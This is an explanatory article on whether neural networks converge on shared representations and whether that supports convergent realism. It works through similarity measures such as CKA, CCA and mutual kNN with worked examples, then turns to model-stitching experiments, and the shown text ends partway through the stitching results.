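# Do neural networks converge on the same representations, and is that evidence for realism?

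## What does it mean to say that neural networks converge, and what is convergent realism?

Representational convergence means that separately trained neural networks encode their inputs in increasingly similar ways as the networks become larger or more capable. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple numerical units called neurons. Training adjusts the connections between neurons until the network does a task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Training rewards the right answer but normally doesn't specify how the network encodes the photograph or text internally, so two networks could do the same task equally well with completely different encodings.

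Researchers began to compare such encodings in the mid-2010s. In 2024 four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed that networks are approaching one common model of the world. They likened the proposal to convergent realism, the view in the philosophy of science that successive theories come closer to the truth. Phillip Isola, the group's senior member, said in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that half the research community finds the proposal obvious and the other half finds it obviously wrong.

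### Representations and kernels

A representation is the list of numbers that a network produces at one of its layers for a given input. Each number is the activation of one neuron, so the list is a vector in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation as a function f: X → ℝⁿ that assigns a vector to every input in some domain X. In practice, the word refers to both the function and the vectors it produces.

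Real layers have thousands of neurons, but two are enough for an example. Suppose that network A receives a picture of a cat, a picture of a dog and a picture of a truck, and assigns them these vectors:

- cat: (1, 0)
- dog: (0.96, 0.28)
- truck: (0, 1)

Each number means little by itself, because the information is in how the vectors relate to one another. The usual way to measure this is the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. For the cat and the dog this gives 1 × 0.96 + 0 × 0.28 = 0.96. All three vectors have length 1, so the inner product is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Network A therefore represents the cat and the dog as very similar and the cat and the truck as unrelated. The table of inner products for all pairs of inputs is the network's kernel, K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩.

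Network B began its training from different random settings. It assigns (0, 1) to the cat, (−0.28, 0.96) to the dog and (−1, 0) to the truck. No picture has the same vector in both networks, and a neuron-by-neuron comparison would find little in common. But their kernels are identical, because B's vectors are A's vectors rotated by a quarter turn. A third network, C, may have a kernel that puts the dog close to the truck, perhaps because both photographs show a street.

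| Pair of pictures | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| cat and truck | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog and truck | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

This is why researchers compare kernels rather than raw vectors. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, point out that running the same training algorithm twice on the same data gives different vectors, because each run starts from a random assignment. The relation of each item to all the others persists from run to run. Representational alignment is the degree to which two kernels agree. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University described it to Quanta Magazine as "the similarity of similarities".

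Kernels also make it possible to compare networks that take different kinds of input. For example, we can give the three photographs to a vision model and a caption for each to a text-only language model. Each model's table then has an entry for "cat and dog", and the two tables can be compared like any others.

Landau and Keren (2026) warn in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that engineers and philosophers of mind use the word "representation" differently. Engineers call any internal encoding a representation if the network can use it. Philosophers usually also require it to play the right kind of role in the system that contains it, so a state that merely varies along with dogs does not yet represent dogs. The kernels above are representations in the engineers' sense, but that does not settle whether they are also representations in the philosophers' sense.

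### Similarity at one time and convergence

Neural networks converge if they become more alike as they get larger or more competent, so a single measurement of similarity cannot establish convergence. Suppose an alignment score runs from 0 to 1. If a pair of small networks and a pair of large ones both score 0.5, the networks in each pair are similar, but there is no convergence. If the small pair scores 0.1 and the large pair 0.2, there is convergence, even though the large networks have less in common than either pair in the first case. Convergence also need not end in full agreement, since the score can level off far below 1.

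Ramidi and Scharp separate five claims that discussions tend to conflate. The first is that encodings of different languages and different kinds of data share a common structure, and the second is that the amount of shared structure is growing. The other three are about what the structure represents: that it accurately represents the world, that its accuracy is increasing, and that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. All the other claims presuppose the first, but several of them are independent of one another. Networks could agree more and more on an inaccurate structure, and their shared structure could become more accurate without growing. Ramidi and Scharp accept that there is a common structure, reject the claim about fundamental reality, and take no stand on the other three. By their account, Huh and colleagues defend all five without really distinguishing them.

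### From the Anna Karenina scenario to the Platonic hypothesis

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) describes two extremes of how training might turn out. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks end up with roughly the same internal representations. For example, all vision networks would contain units that respond to curves, and better networks would contain better ones. The name comes from the first line of Tolstoy's novel: "All happy families are alike; each unhappy family is unhappy in ..." In the "snowflakes" scenario, networks that differ in starting point, design or task end up with completely incompatible representations, however well they perform.

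Bansal and colleagues drew two predictions from the Anna Karenina scenario. The first, "All roads lead to Rome", was that successful networks with different starting points, designs and tasks would have similar representations, so one could plug the early layers of one network into another without much loss in performance. The second, "More is better", was that larger networks, and those trained with more data or computation, would learn better versions of the same representations, so the early layers of a strong network would improve a weaker one. The second prediction adds a direction to the similarity, because it implies that weak and strong networks follow the same path and the strong ones are further along it.

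Neither prediction refers to the world, so a set of networks could fulfil both and still agree on an artefact. Suppose every available photograph of a boat also shows water. As networks improved, they might all come to represent boats as similar to lakes and unlike trucks, and a boat on a trailer would mislead them all in the same way. Their agreement would be real, but it would reflect how people photograph boats.

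The Platonic representation hypothesis closes this gap by stipulation. Huh and colleagues conjecture that networks with different objectives, trained on different data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text), are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". They say the hypothesis holds if we are in an Anna Karenina scenario and the "happy representation" on which networks converge also reflects a statistical model of the underlying reality. Evidence that networks converge is therefore not automatically evidence that they converge on a model of reality.

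The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows that outside objects cast on a wall. For Huh and colleagues, the shadows are the training data, and the world that casts them is labelled Z. An image X and a written description Y of the same scene are both projections of Z. A network that models the images well and a network that models the descriptions well therefore both indirectly model Z, which is supposed to explain why their kernels come to match. On this account, as data, tasks and networks grow, the representations have to capture more information about Z, and alignment increases toward an endpoint. If strong networks agree after training on the same dataset, they may only have become better at picking up its quirks. Agreement is harder to explain that way when the networks were trained on different datasets, and harder still when one was trained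 only on images and the other only on text.

The allegory makes the hypothesis's claim about reality seem clearer than it is. Huh and colleagues use "a model of reality" to mean a representation of the joint distribution over the events that generate the data, that is, of how probable each combination of events is. They work this out mathematically for an idealised world of discrete events, but they call the result only one candidate for the form of the shared representation, and they allow that an "event" may be just a variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. Landau and Keren accordingly distinguish a modest reading, that networks come to share a statistical model of whatever produces their observations, from a strong one, that networks are recovering the structure of reality itself. The modest reading leaves open the nature of what produces the observations.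 Ramidi and Scharp read the hypothesis more strongly still, as a claim about the world's fundamental level. The debate has since produced rival hypotheses about what networks share, and Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) try to order them within one general theory in *From Plato to Aristotle*.

### Convergent realism and its rival

Huh and colleagues say that their hypothesis is "related to" convergent realism, which they describe as the view that science is converging on truth. They cite several philosophical works on this view, including Hardin and Rosenberg's *In defense of convergent realism* (1982). According to Landau and Keren, this reference makes the strong reading hard to avoid.

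Convergent realism is a form of scientific realism. The entry *Scientific Realism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides scientific realism into three commitments. The metaphysical commitment is that the world science investigates exists independently of minds. The semantic commitment is that scientific claims, including those about things too small or remote to see, are literally true or false. The epistemological commitment is that our best theories give us knowledge of that world because they are true or approximately true. Realists include "approximately" because they expect most current theories to be false in some detail.

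Convergent realists add a claim about history. Boyd (1983), in *On the Current Status of the Issue of Scientific Realism*, describes it as the claim that mature sciences progress largely through successively more accurate approximations to the truth about both observable and unobservable things, with later theories building on the knowledge in earlier ones. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, set out a more detailed version in order to attack it. In this version, the central terms of a mature theory refer to things that exist, and later theories preserve the relations that earlier ones described, so that the earlier theory survives as a limiting case. For example, Newton's mechanics survives within Einstein's for speeds far below that of light. A new theory should also explain why its predecessor worked as well as it did.

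The main argument for convergent realism is the no-miracles argument, named after Hilary Putnam's remark that the success of science would be a miracle on any philosophy other than realism. Laudan reconstructs it as follows. Theories that are approximately true will typically succeed in prediction and explanation, and theories whose central terms refer to real things will generally succeed too. Scientific theories do succeed, so they are probably approximately true and their terms probably refer. This is an inference to the best explanation, because realists hold that truth explains the observed success of science better than anything else does. It is not a deduction, so the premises could be true and the conclusion false.

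In 1962, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend gave philosophers a reason to expect something different when both described certain successive theories as incommensurable. The word means "without a common measure", as the side and the diagonal of a square have no common unit of length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives the word "planet" as an example. Ptolemy's followers called the sun a planet but not the earth, and Copernicus's followers did the reverse. Both sides called Mars a planet, so the change of theory moved Mars from the sun's group to the earth's. This change in which things count as similar looks like the disagreement between networks A and C above.

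Kuhn did not conclude that such theories cannot be compared, or that choosing between them is irrational, but he rejected the idea that science progresses by getting closer to the truth. He thought science moves away from the anomalies in its current theory, much as evolution proceeds without a fixed goal, and is not guided by nature to one uniquely correct account. Boyd notes that someone with Kuhn's outlook can still speak of theories coming closer to the truth, but only within a single tradition. If Kuhn's view applies to neural networks, capable networks with sufficiently different histories may divide the same inputs into categories that cut across each other, and greater capability need not make those categories more alike.

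### The inference from networks to the world

The argument from neural networks resembles the no-miracles argument, but it starts from agreement where Putnam started from success. Realists have a closer model for it in what philosophers call corroboration. Ian Hacking's example is the dense bodies in blood platelets. A light microscope and an electron microscope work by very different physical processes, and when both show the same bodies, the case for their reality is much stronger than either instrument could make alone. On the realist's account separately trained networks are like such instruments. Put in full, the inference has four steps:

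1. Separately trained networks have similar representations.
2. The similarity grows with capability.
3. The best explanation of this is a structure in the world, and not shared data, shared design or the way researchers measure similarity.
4. Humans track the same structure.

Experiments can directly test the claims that networks are similar and that the similarity grows, provided that the scores measure what researchers think they measure. The strength of the claim about the best explanation depends on how well rival explanations account for the results. Two language models may agree, and even share the same errors, because they were trained on many of the same web pages or because their builders chose nearly the same architecture. An alignment score may also rise for reasons unrelated to what the networks have learned.

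The argument involves humans because convergent realism is a view about human science. Networks might converge on a real structure that plays no part in human perception or theory. Their agreement would then be evidence about the world, but it would give us no reason to think our own theories are getting closer to describing it.

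## How is the similarity of two representations measured?

To measure the similarity of two representations, researchers give both networks the same inputs, record the activations and reduce the two sets of numbers to a single score. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compares 24 of the many available scores. Two scores can give very different results for the same pair of networks, because each is affected by some differences between representations and not by others.

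### What a measure should disregard

Suppose we show n inputs to a network and record the activations of p neurons. These form a table X with n rows and p columns. Showing the same inputs to a second network gives a table Y, which also has n rows but may have a different number of columns. Researchers usually centre each column by subtracting its mean before comparing the tables.

The columns of the two tables don't correspond, as with the rotated vectors for the cat, the dog and the truck. We could also shuffle a layer's neurons, along with their connections, without changing the network's output, and many other changes preserve it too. The next layer multiplies the activations X by a table of weights W. If we replace X by XA, for any invertible matrix A, and W by A⁻¹W, the product is still XW. The matrix A might rotate the representation, stretch it in some directions or skew it.

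A similarity measure should arguably be invariant to every invertible linear map, meaning that applying such a map to a representation doesn't change the score. A weaker requirement is invariance to orthogonal maps, such as rotations, reflections and shuffles of the neurons, which preserve all distances and angles, and to isotropic scaling, which multiplies all activations by the same number.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argued for the weaker requirement on two grounds. The first is a theorem. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, a measure invariant to every invertible linear map gives the same score to every representation whose vectors are linearly independent. For example, a layer with three neurons could represent a cat, a dog and a truck as three vectors at right angles, or it could place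 the cat and the dog close together. An invertible linear map turns one arrangement into the other, so the measure gives both the same score. The theorem matters in practice because real layers often have more neurons than the researcher has inputs.

The other reason for a measure to take stretching into account is that training depends on scale. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks with different random starting points develop similar large directions of variation. A measure that disregards stretching gives the same score whether two networks match only in their largest directions or only in their smallest.

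### The main measures

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is invariant to every invertible linear map. It finds one weighted combination of X's neurons and one of Y's whose values correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds the next best pair of combinations, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until the smaller layer, with p neurons, has no directions left:

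ρᵢ = max corr(Xwᵢ, Yvᵢ)

CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) counts every pair of directions equally, so a direction that is mostly noise affects the result as much as the direction with the most variance. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) reduces this problem by applying CCA only to each representation's top principal components, which are its directions of greatest variation. It keeps enough of them to account for a fixed share of the variance, often 99%. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but gives more weight to those that account for more of the layer's activity.

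Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each network, the researcher lists the distances d between all pairs of inputs and then correlates the two lists:

RSA = corr(d_X, d_Y)

Rotating or uniformly scaling a representation doesn't change this score if the distances are Euclidean. The score does depend on the type of correlation, because Pearson's uses the sizes of the distances while Spearman's uses only their order, as *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) points out.

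Linear CKA compares inner products where RSA compares distances. Kornblith and colleagues introduced it as a measure for neural networks:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F)

Here ‖M‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The numerator equals the result of multiplying the two centred kernels entry by entry and adding up the products. If we write each kernel out as one long list of numbers, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It is invariant to orthogonal maps and isotropic scaling, but stretching a single direction changes it. Kornblith and colleagues also rewrote the numerator in terms of principal components:

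‖YᵀX‖²_F = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩²

In this formula, λᵢ is proportional to the variance of X's i-th component, μⱼ is proportional to the variance of Y's j-th component, and ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩ measures the agreement between those two components. The components with the most variance dominate CKA. If two networks share a large component and another with a tenth of its variance, the large one contributes a hundred times as much.

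The Procrustes distance takes its name from the innkeeper of Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit the bed. It rotates one representation to fit the other as well as possible and measures the remaining mismatch:

d = min ‖Y − XR‖²_F over all orthogonal R = ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖YᵀX‖_*

The last term, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values of YᵀX. Researchers usually rescale both tables to unit size so that the distance runs from 0 for a perfect fit to 2. The distance has the same invariances as CKA, but large components dominate it less. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that disturbing one component affects CKA in proportion to the square of the component's variance. The effect on a close relative of the Procrustes distance is proportional only to the variance.

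The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score, which Huh and colleagues used for their main evidence, disregards much more. For each input i, it takes the k nearest other inputs in each network, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and counts how many are on both lists:

mutual kNN = (1/nk) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)|

This score depends only on the order of each input's distances to the others, not on their sizes. Shi and colleagues note that pairing the inputs at random gives an average score of k/(n − 1). A score of 0.1 may therefore be far above chance or no better than chance, depending on k and n.

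### Six inputs and several answers

Suppose that two networks with two neurons each receive photographs of three cats and three trucks, and represent them as follows:

| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| cat 1 | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| cat 2 | (10, 1) | (10, 3) |
| cat 3 | (10, 3) | (10, 1) |
| truck 1 | (−10, 0) | (−10, 0) |
| truck 2 | (−10, 1) | (−10, 3) |
| truck 3 | (−10, 3) | (−10, 1) |

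The first coordinate already has a mean of 0. The second has a mean of 4/3 in both networks, so centring turns its values into −4/3, −1/3 and 5/3 in network A and −4/3, 5/3 and −1/3 in network B. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the matrices in the CKA formula have only two entries that aren't zero:

- XᵀX and YᵀY both have 6 × 10² = 600 for the first coordinate and 2 × (16/9 + 1/9 + 25/9) = 28/3 for the second.
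- YᵀX has 600 for the first coordinate and 2 × (16/9 − 5/9 − 5/9) = 4/3 for the second.

CKA = (600² + (4/3)²) / (600² + (28/3)²) = 360,001.8 / 360,087.1 ≈ 0.9998

By this measure the two networks are almost identical. Mutual kNN with k = 1 instead compares each input's single nearest neighbour in the two networks. In network A, cat 1 is nearest to cat 2, cat 2 to cat 1, and cat 3 to cat 2. In network B, cat 1 is nearest to cat 3, cat 2 to cat 3, and cat 3 to cat 1. No cat has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, and the trucks follow the same pattern, so the score is 0/6 = 0. Random pairing would give 1/5 on average. With k = 2, each cat's neighbours are the other two cats in both networks, and the score is 1.

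The other measures fall in between:

| Measure | Score for networks A and B |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.9998 |
| RSA, Pearson | 0.99 |
| RSA, Spearman | 0.77 |
| CCA | 0.57 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | 0.57 |
| SVCCA, keeping 98% of the variance | 1 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect fit, 2 the maximum) | 0.026 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 1 | 0 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 2 | 1 |

CCA averages the correlation between the first coordinates, which is 1, and the correlation between the second coordinates, which is 1/7, to give 0.57. The first coordinate accounts for 98.5% of the variance, so SVCCA drops the second at a 98% cutoff and keeps it at a 99% cutoff.

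These scores are all correct, but they measure different things. The networks all group photographs of cats together, but they differ in which cat photographs they place closest to each other. CKA mostly measures the shared grouping, while mutual kNN with k = 1 measures only whether the nearest neighbors match. "Similar" therefore has no definite meaning until we name the measure and its settings.

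Conversely, Shi and colleagues prove that two representations can agree on the order of all distances, and therefore on every neighbour, while their CKA is close to zero. They also use an idealised model to show how this could arise. In the model, two learners train with different contrastive objectives, which reward a network for placing matching inputs close together. The learners come to agree on the order of all distances but not on their relative sizes, and more training data doesn't remove the difference. According to Shi and colleagues, exact agreement on the distances guarantees agreement on the neighbours, but not the other way round. The example of the cats and trucks shows that a nearly perfect score doesn't guarantee agreement on the neighbours.

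### Matching layers across training runs

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on a case where they thought the right answer was clear. They trained ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design from different random starting points. For each layer of one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another network, and counted the result as correct if the two layers were in the same position. Linear CKA was correct 99.3% of the time. Linear regression, which predicts one layer's activations from the other's, was correct 45.4% of the time, the better version of SVCCA 15.1%, and plain CCA 10.6% or 1.4%, depending on how it averaged the correlations.

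This result helped make linear CKA the usual choice, but it doesn't hold for every kind of network. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on transformers, the design behind most language models, all the measures did reasonably well and one form of CCA was among the best.

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) found the same weakness of CCA in language models. They compared pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random starting points. PWCCA rated the first model's seventh layer as less similar to the second model's seventh layer than to any other layer of the first model. CKA could distinguish the second model's seventh layer from layers four or ten of the first. Procrustes distance distinguished layers only when they were four or five apart.

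A measure can match layers correctly and still give high scores to networks that have learned different things. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) compared three image networks: one trained normally, one trained on randomly assigned labels and one not trained. The normal network's early layers had relatively high CKA with those of the other two, but the three networks' early layers responded to drastically different image patterns and weren't equally useful as input to classifiers. Kornblith and colleagues had reported much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks, so the size of this problem probably depends on the network and the layer.

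### Do the scores track what a network can do?

Ding and colleagues proposed that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. They tested measures by deleting the principal components of a BERT layer, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they trained a simple classifier on what remained to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They counted the damage as detectable when the measured difference between the damaged layer and the original was larger than the difference between two models trained from different random starting points.

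For BERT's last layer, CKA passed this threshold only after 97% of the components were deleted, when the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). Procrustes distance passed it after about 85% were deleted, when accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA after about 55%, when accuracy was 75%. Two representations can therefore have a high CKA score even when one has lost much of the information a task needs, if that information is in the smaller components.

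Ding and colleagues then turned the idea into a set of benchmarks. For each pair of representations, they took the difference in accuracy on some task and the dissimilarity according to each measure, and calculated the rank correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure put all the pairs in the right order. For language models they found:

| What varied | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
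|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point and layer (film reviews) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Starting point and deleted components | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random choices in final training (unusual sentences) | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random choices in all training (sentences with numbers) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance was never far behind the best measure in the first three tests, which is why Ding and colleagues recommended it. All three measures failed the last test, where the models differed noticeably in how well they handled unfamiliar sentences, but their similarity scores were almost unrelated to those differences. The third row also complicates the idea that a measure should ignore the random starting point, because some differences between training runs affect behaviour. PWCCA may have done slightly better there because it responds to those differences.

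### Changing the score without changing the behaviour

CKA can also be low for networks that do the same thing. Davari and colleagues proved this for a very simple change. Take a set of representations X, leave a subset S where it is, and move all the other points a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the altered set approaches

(ρ / (1 − ρ)) · (‖mean of S‖² / mean of ‖x‖²) · √D

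Here ρ is the share of points that stay in place, for ρ up to one half, and D is the effective number of dimensions of X. The same limit covers a single outlier, with ρ = 1/n. With 10,000 inputs, the first factor is about 0.0001, and the other factors are usually too small to make up for it. One input far enough from the rest can therefore reduce the score almost to zero, even if the other 9,999 haven't moved. This happens because the outlier creates the largest direction of variation in one of the kernels, and CKA depends mostly on the largest directions.

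Davari and colleagues moved some of an image classifier's representations in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered sets fell quickly to 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort both with more than 90% accuracy.

They also altered the scores deliberately. They took a network that classified 85.9% of its images correctly and trained it further, with an added objective that pushed the CKA between its layers towards chosen values and kept its outputs the same. Accuracy was 85.5% when they raised the CKA between all layers and 85.4% when they lowered it. They also made the table of CKA scores between layers look like a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the network with raised scores, training had moved a group of points from one class away from the rest, much as in the theorem.

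The networks that produced goblins were deliberately trained to do so, and Davari and colleagues say that some of these changes may not occur in many applications. Their result still limits what one can conclude from a score alone, especially for downloaded models whose training history is unknown. They recommend using several measures.

CKA can also be low without this kind of distortion. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function and contain the same information while their CKA tends to zero, and that duplicate neurons alone can cause this. Suppose two layers both encode a picture's brightness and size, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. One layer has 100 neurons for brightness and one for size, and the other has the reverse. Their CKA is (100 + 100) / (100² + 1), or about 0.02, although any later layer could read both brightness and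 size from either layer.

Researchers can make CKA less dependent on large distances by replacing the inner product with a kernel that counts only nearby inputs. In an artificial test by Davari and colleagues, moving half the points away did not affect the narrowest version of this kernel. But it matched only 80.6% of layers correctly in the test by Kornblith and colleagues. It also depends more on the choice of inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that it needed about 30,000 images to give stable scores, compared with 10,000 for linear CKA.

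### No measure is best everywhere

The largest comparison of measures so far, by Klabunde and colleagues, covered 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Two of its six tests checked whether networks with less similar representations also differed more in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three others used groups of networks that should have learned different things, so a good measure should rate networks from the same group as more similar than networks from different groups. In one of these three, the training data contained artificial marks that gave away the right answer, and the marks were more reliable for some groups than for others. The sixth test checked whether similarity declined with the distance between layers.

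No measure did well in every case. Linear CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, a relative of mutual kNN that divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear on at least one list, ranked first for images. The results also varied from test to test. On a scale where 1 is perfect, CKA scored 1 at separating image networks that relied on different marks, but only 0.38 for BERT models.

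Seemingly minor settings had large effects. Klabunde and colleagues included two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether the researcher first rescales the representations to the same overall size. For one graph network, the version with rescaling had a correlation of 0.63 with differences in the networks' predictions, while the version without it had a correlation of −0.18. CKA also has variants, and *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) found that they gave different scores for the same synthetic data. CKA scores from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

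Even so, the measures often give similar results. *Shared representations in brains and models* calculated CKA and Pearson RSA for many brain regions, and their scores had a correlation of 0.91. The choice of measure matters most when a conclusion depends on fine detail or a modest trend. None of the six tests by Klabunde and colleagues compares an image network with a text network, which is the comparison that matters most to the Platonic hypothesis, so we can't use their rankings to choose a measure for it.

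### What a high score allows us to conclude

| Measure | What a high score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | A linear map can recover the directions of the smaller layer from the other | How large those directions are; with more neurons than inputs, everything |
| SVCCA | The same, for the directions above the cutoff | Everything below the cutoff |
| RSA | Broadly the same pairs of inputs are close together or far apart | The order within tight groups |
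| Linear CKA | The largest directions of variation match | Smaller directions, including ones a task needs; nearest neighbours |
| Procrustes (low distance) | A rotation fits one representation closely to the other | Details smaller than the remaining mismatch |
| Mutual kNN | The same inputs are neighbours at the chosen k | Distances, and how groups lie relative to one another |

A high score on one measure sometimes guarantees a high score on another. For instance, *Contravariance Theory* proves that high linear CKA implies a good Procrustes fit once the representations are on the same scale. It also notes that a CKA score normally holds only for the inputs used to compute it. Two networks with similar representations of cats and trucks may therefore represent X-rays differently.

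To be evidence of convergence, scores must also be comparable across networks of different sizes. Shi and colleagues show that the CKA of randomly paired inputs rises with the effective number of dimensions of the representations, so CKA could increase from small networks to large ones even if the networks had no more in common. These scores also don't measure whether one network could use what the other has computed. Testing that requires connecting the two networks.

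## Can one network work with another network's representation?

Model stitching joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another to test whether the second network can perform its task using the first one's representation.

### How stitching works

Suppose we have two trained image classifiers, A and B. To stitch them, we do the following:

1. Freeze both networks, so that none of their weights can change.
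2. Cut both networks after some layer ℓ, and keep the early layers of B and the late layers of A.
3. Put a small trainable map s between the two parts.
4. Train only s, usually on labelled images from A's own task.
5. Compare the error of the combination on new images with the error of the intact network A.

Bansal and colleagues call the difference in error the stitching penalty:

penalty = min over s of L(A₍>ℓ₎ ∘ s ∘ B₍≤ℓ₎) − L(A)

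Here L is the error, B₍≤ℓ₎ is the early part of B and A₍>ℓ₎ is the late part of A. If A misclassifies 7% of images and the combined network misclassifies 9%, the penalty is two percentage points. This penalty is easier to interpret than the difference between CKA scores of 0.8 and 0.9.

Some map is necessary because the neurons of the two networks don't correspond. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014), Lenc and Vedaldi joined networks without a trained map, and the error was above 99%. But the map must be weak. If s were itself a deep network, it could learn to classify images from almost any input, and we would learn nothing about B from its success. For image networks, Bansal and colleagues used a 1 × 1 convolution, which applies the same linear map to the activations at each position in the image. It can't combine information from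 different positions, so it can't detect an edge or an ear that B hasn't detected.

To check that the map was weak enough, Bansal and colleagues also stitched in the early layers of an untrained network. The penalty was high, especially at later layers. When they trained all the late layers of A along with the map, the test no longer reliably distinguished a trained network from an untrained one.

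Some differences that affect similarity scores don't affect stitching. For example, appending 1,000 random numbers to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, but a stitching map can drop them. Stitching can also work in one direction and fail in the other, so *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) counts two representations as functionally similar only if there is a good map each way. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) links stitching to similarity scores mathematically, by deriving an upper bound on the error after stitching from the alignment of the two kernels.

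### Early layers, late layers and different training

Lenc and Vedaldi stitched three networks into AlexNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, which is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. One of the three had also learned from ImageNet, one from Places, a collection of photographs of scenes, and one from a mixture of both. The intact AlexNet had an error of 43%. The combinations had these errors on ImageNet:

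| Cut after | Donor trained on ImageNet | Donor trained on both | Donor trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Layer 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| Layer 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| Layer 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| Layer 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

The first layer was fully interchangeable, even between a network trained on objects and one trained on scenes. At the fifth layer, using the scene network's representation raised the error by 22 points, but the combined network still did far better than guessing, which would be wrong 99.9% of the time. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers encode images generically and later layers are more specific to the task.

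Bansal and colleagues stitched several self-supervised networks, each with a simple classifier trained on top, into a supervised network of the same design. Supervised networks learn from labelled images, while self-supervised networks learn without labels, for instance by giving two altered copies of the same photograph similar representations. All the networks were trained on ImageNet. Stitching lowered accuracy by at most about 5 percentage points at any layer. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, it lowered accuracy by at most 3 points, while the CKA between the same networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer.

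Networks trained on poor labels often still learned usable early layers. One network learned only to separate animals from objects, and another learned from CIFAR-10 with half the labels random. In both cases, the first half of the network's layers worked as well in a normal ten-category network as that network's own layers. The swap failed only when all the labels were random.

These experiments support the prediction that successful networks learn similar representations. Bansal and colleagues also tested whether better networks learn better versions of the same representations. They stitched a network trained on 25,000 images into one trained on 10,000, and the combination performed better than the weaker network. Early layers from a wide network likewise improved a narrow one, but early layers from a narrow network did not improve a wide one. The networks in these comparisons had closely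 related designs and learned from the same collection of images, so we can't tell from these results whether networks with little in common would also work together.

### Stitching networks that use different information

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, connected a late layer of one small image network to a much earlier layer of another and still got high accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a stitch matches similar representations. They suggested that the stitch was instead producing some other input that made the second network give the right answers.

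*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) tested this with networks known to use different information. The researchers started from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and gave each digit its own background colour, so that a network could recognise a 7 by its shape or by its colour. They trained one network on digits with random background colours, which made only shape useful, and another on patches of plain colour with no digits. When they stitched the colour network into the shape network, the combination was more accurate than the intact shape network.

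The colour network might still have passed on some shape information, because the pictures contained digits. Smith and colleagues therefore trained and tested another map on colour patches alone, with a receiving network that had only ever seen grey digits. On its own, the receiving network classified 99.0% of grey digits correctly. With the colour network in front of it, it assigned 100% of the colour patches to the "right" digit, wherever they cut the networks.

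They then removed the first network. They drew ten random vectors, made 6,000 noisy copies of each and treated these as the representations of ten classes. The noise stitched perfectly into a digit classifier. Similar noise stitched into an ImageNet classifier with 96.6% accuracy at the third of six possible cuts and 100% at the last three.

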